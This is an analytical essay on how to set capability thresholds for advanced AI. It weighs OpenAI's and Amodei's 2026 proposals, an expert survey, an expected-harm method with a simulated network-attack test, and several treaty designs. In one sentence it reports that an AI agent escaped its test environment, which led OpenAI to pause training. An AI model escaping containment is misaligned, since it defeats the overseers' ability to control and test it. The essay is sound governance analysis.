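In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they give no number. They want labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Like Pachocki, they would measure progress by perplexity and tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin reports, the post sets no penalty for labs that break the rules.

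The phrase "relative to people" leaves a lot to later judgement. Altman added that the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). If a scientist with an AI assistant counts as a more capable human, each new model would justify a higher limit for the next. The wording allows this reading, though Altman and Brockman may not intend it.

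OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it doesn't name an institution that would do so. Until one exists, the labs would judge themselves. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a proposal meant as a starting point, but it is correct that the proposal would place no limits on a lab today. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, but it decided for itself when to stop.

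### Amodei's principles

On the same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". Unlike MIRI, Amodei thinks halting development is neither feasible nor desirable.

Amodei specifies who would judge AI models more clearly than the standard they would apply. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government testers or licensed private ones could block a model's release and even its training for internal use. Embedded evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, as bank supervisors do. Under the fifth principle, capability thresholds would stop models whose safety and security had not kept pace with their capabilities. Amodei gives no figure for those thresholds, so the testers or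 a later regulator would have to set one.

Parekh relays a Reuters report that Amodei's speed limit would legally require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier", and Lotz (2026) describes this wait as experimental in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

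An exact number of days thus depends on an undefined phrase. A lab could bring out a series of modest improvements and argue that none was "significantly" better than the last. Anthropic also lets staff use the new model for safety research during its 14 days, and some research makes a model both safer and more capable. A strict evaluator inside the lab could address both problems. Without one, the company would decide for itself when the period had started and which work was exempt.

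*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had raised that question about Amodei's first essay, in September. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he doubted that the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November principles partly address his doubt, because outsiders could block a model. Congress would still have to decide how independent a licensed private tester must be.

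### What 166 experts thought

Between August and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed experts and ran a public consultation, in a project that involved Oxford University's AI governance initiative and the OECD. They invited 379 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These average scores bear most directly on exact cut-offs:

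| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof, meaning frequently updated | 1.47 |
| Nobody should use compute alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out systems for closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
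| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts cared much more about whether outsiders can check a threshold than about whether it is numerical. The statement about numbers had the survey's largest share of neutral answers, at 32%. The experts' preference fits the arms-control record, where exact limits helped mainly when the parties could also measure compliance. However, the experts may have assumed that a threshold outsiders can check will usually include a number.

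Respondents disagreed most about whether any thresholds should use training compute. In the public consultation, which drew 45 people, the usual arguments came up that compute is easy to measure but is an imperfect proxy. Twenty-six participants wanted compute thresholds alongside other types of threshold, three thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, and four strongly opposed them.

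Respondents from companies slightly opposed using compute to select systems for scrutiny, with an average of −0.17, while everyone else favoured it, with an average of 0.79. Companies have an interest in opposing the scrutiny because they would bear its cost, but they also know best how much ability can come from sources other than compute. The gap may rest on very few people, since all the averages Schuett and colleagues report for this comparison are multiples of one twelfth for the company group and one thirty-third for the rest, which suggests groups of 12 and 33 respondents.

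The experts were also neutral, at 0.00, on whether crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision such as a ban on release. But they agreed, at 0.97, that a developer who crosses a compute threshold should do further risk assessments.

A survey like this can show which designs informed people would resist, but not which ones work, because in 2024 hardly anyone had experience of a binding AI threshold. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, so the questionnaire may have biased answers towards them. The answers also predate DeepSeek's V3 and most of the gains from reinforcement learning, which might have made the experts more sceptical of compute thresholds. Nearly half of those who gave their location lived in the United States or Britain, so the averages are weak evidence of what China would accept.

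### Deriving a threshold from expected harm

AI companies already set capability thresholds in their safety policies, but when the wording is vague, the company decides what it means. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that "significantly help" expert teams create biological or chemical weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. In April 2026 the company wrote that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave such help. It judged that its new model had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading didn't match the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably change the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but outsiders could not check, and a government would hardly accept the same reasoning from a rival.

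Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, who discuss this case, try to replace such wording with common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit. For misuse, they start from the harm that a model would add in a year. For each type of attack $j$, let $N_j$ be the number of attempts, $P_j$ the chance that one succeeds and $h_j$ the harm from a success. The added harm is

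$$\Delta H = \sum_j \left(N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0}\right)$$

where the superscript 0 marks the world without the model. They then multiply the harm with AI by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, less for restricted access, and possibly more if anyone can download the model.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. To get below $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of a catastrophe, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. They stress that most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and that their estimate of existing cybercrime could be several times too high or too low. A treaty limit set in dollars of expected harm would track the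 danger closely, but rival experts could reach almost any total by changing the assumptions.

Their proposed trigger is therefore a test result. A model needs stronger safeguards if it completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network even once, using at most 100 million tokens and a fixed set of tools. No model from before 2026 had done so. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both would have needed stronger safeguards under a shared test. Under the companies' own policies, GPT-5.5 triggered OpenAI's cyber threshold, but the more capable Mythos Preview triggered no formal step because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

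To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. The number of attempts matters much more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of 10 attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all of 50. Treaty drafters would have to fix the number of attempts in advance, because it effectively sets how capable a model may be.

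The method gave no usable threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check the estimates against real cases, and no test covers every step of an attack while leaving room for models' scores to rise.

For AI that automates AI research, the team stops using expected harm to set the threshold and instead looks for common ground in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It proposes a threshold at which a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Because the labs would have made at least 15 months of normal progress in three months by the time a model met this threshold, it is better suited to warning of rapid progress than to limiting it.

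The threshold also depends on how the parties measure progress. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster this year, which could count as crossing the threshold, but the capability indexes show no crossing. Inspectors would also have to establish that a model caused the speed-up. The parties could argue about every part of the sentence except the exact figure, "five times."

Anterola and colleagues accept that no authority can yet enforce a shared minimum. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan, but not for choosing a weaker threshold than its competitors. They think the EU's code of practice or a successor to SB 53 might eventually make a shared minimum enforceable.

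### The designs compared

Drafters can combine these designs, and the MIRI draft uses several at once.

| Design | Example | How it meets gaming | How it is updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | A global compute cap | Relies on counting rules, since developers know exactly where to stop | By amendment, unless the treaty lets someone change it |
| Number with a margin | MIRI's ban at 10^24, set below the 2025 frontier | Small evasions stay short of the danger, if the drafters guessed its position well | Technical body for 30 days, then the US and China together |
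| Tiers | MIRI's lines at 10^22 and 10^24 | Inspectors see medium-sized runs and can refuse them | The same, with each line movable separately |
| Number that triggers an assessment | The EU's 10^25 | Developers gain less by staying below, and officials can designate a model below the line | European Commission, unless the Parliament or member governments object |
| General clause with a body to interpret it | MIRI's research ban | Can cover tricks that nobody foresaw, but parties can argue over the words | By new rulings, with no change to the text |

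A single number requires the least of the parties after they sign, which may appeal to governments that distrust each other, but it also becomes outdated fastest. A margin gives the parties more time but bans systems that are probably harmless. MIRI's margin would have banned new models of a size that several companies were already giving away. Tiers and assessments ban fewer harmless systems, but they need inspectors with access to the labs' code and data, which companies and governments guard closely.

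A general clause works best for unforeseen developments if both sides accept the body that interprets it. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each veto that body's decisions. Either could therefore block a ruling that its own researchers had violated the clause, leaving the two governments to argue over what "materially advance" means.
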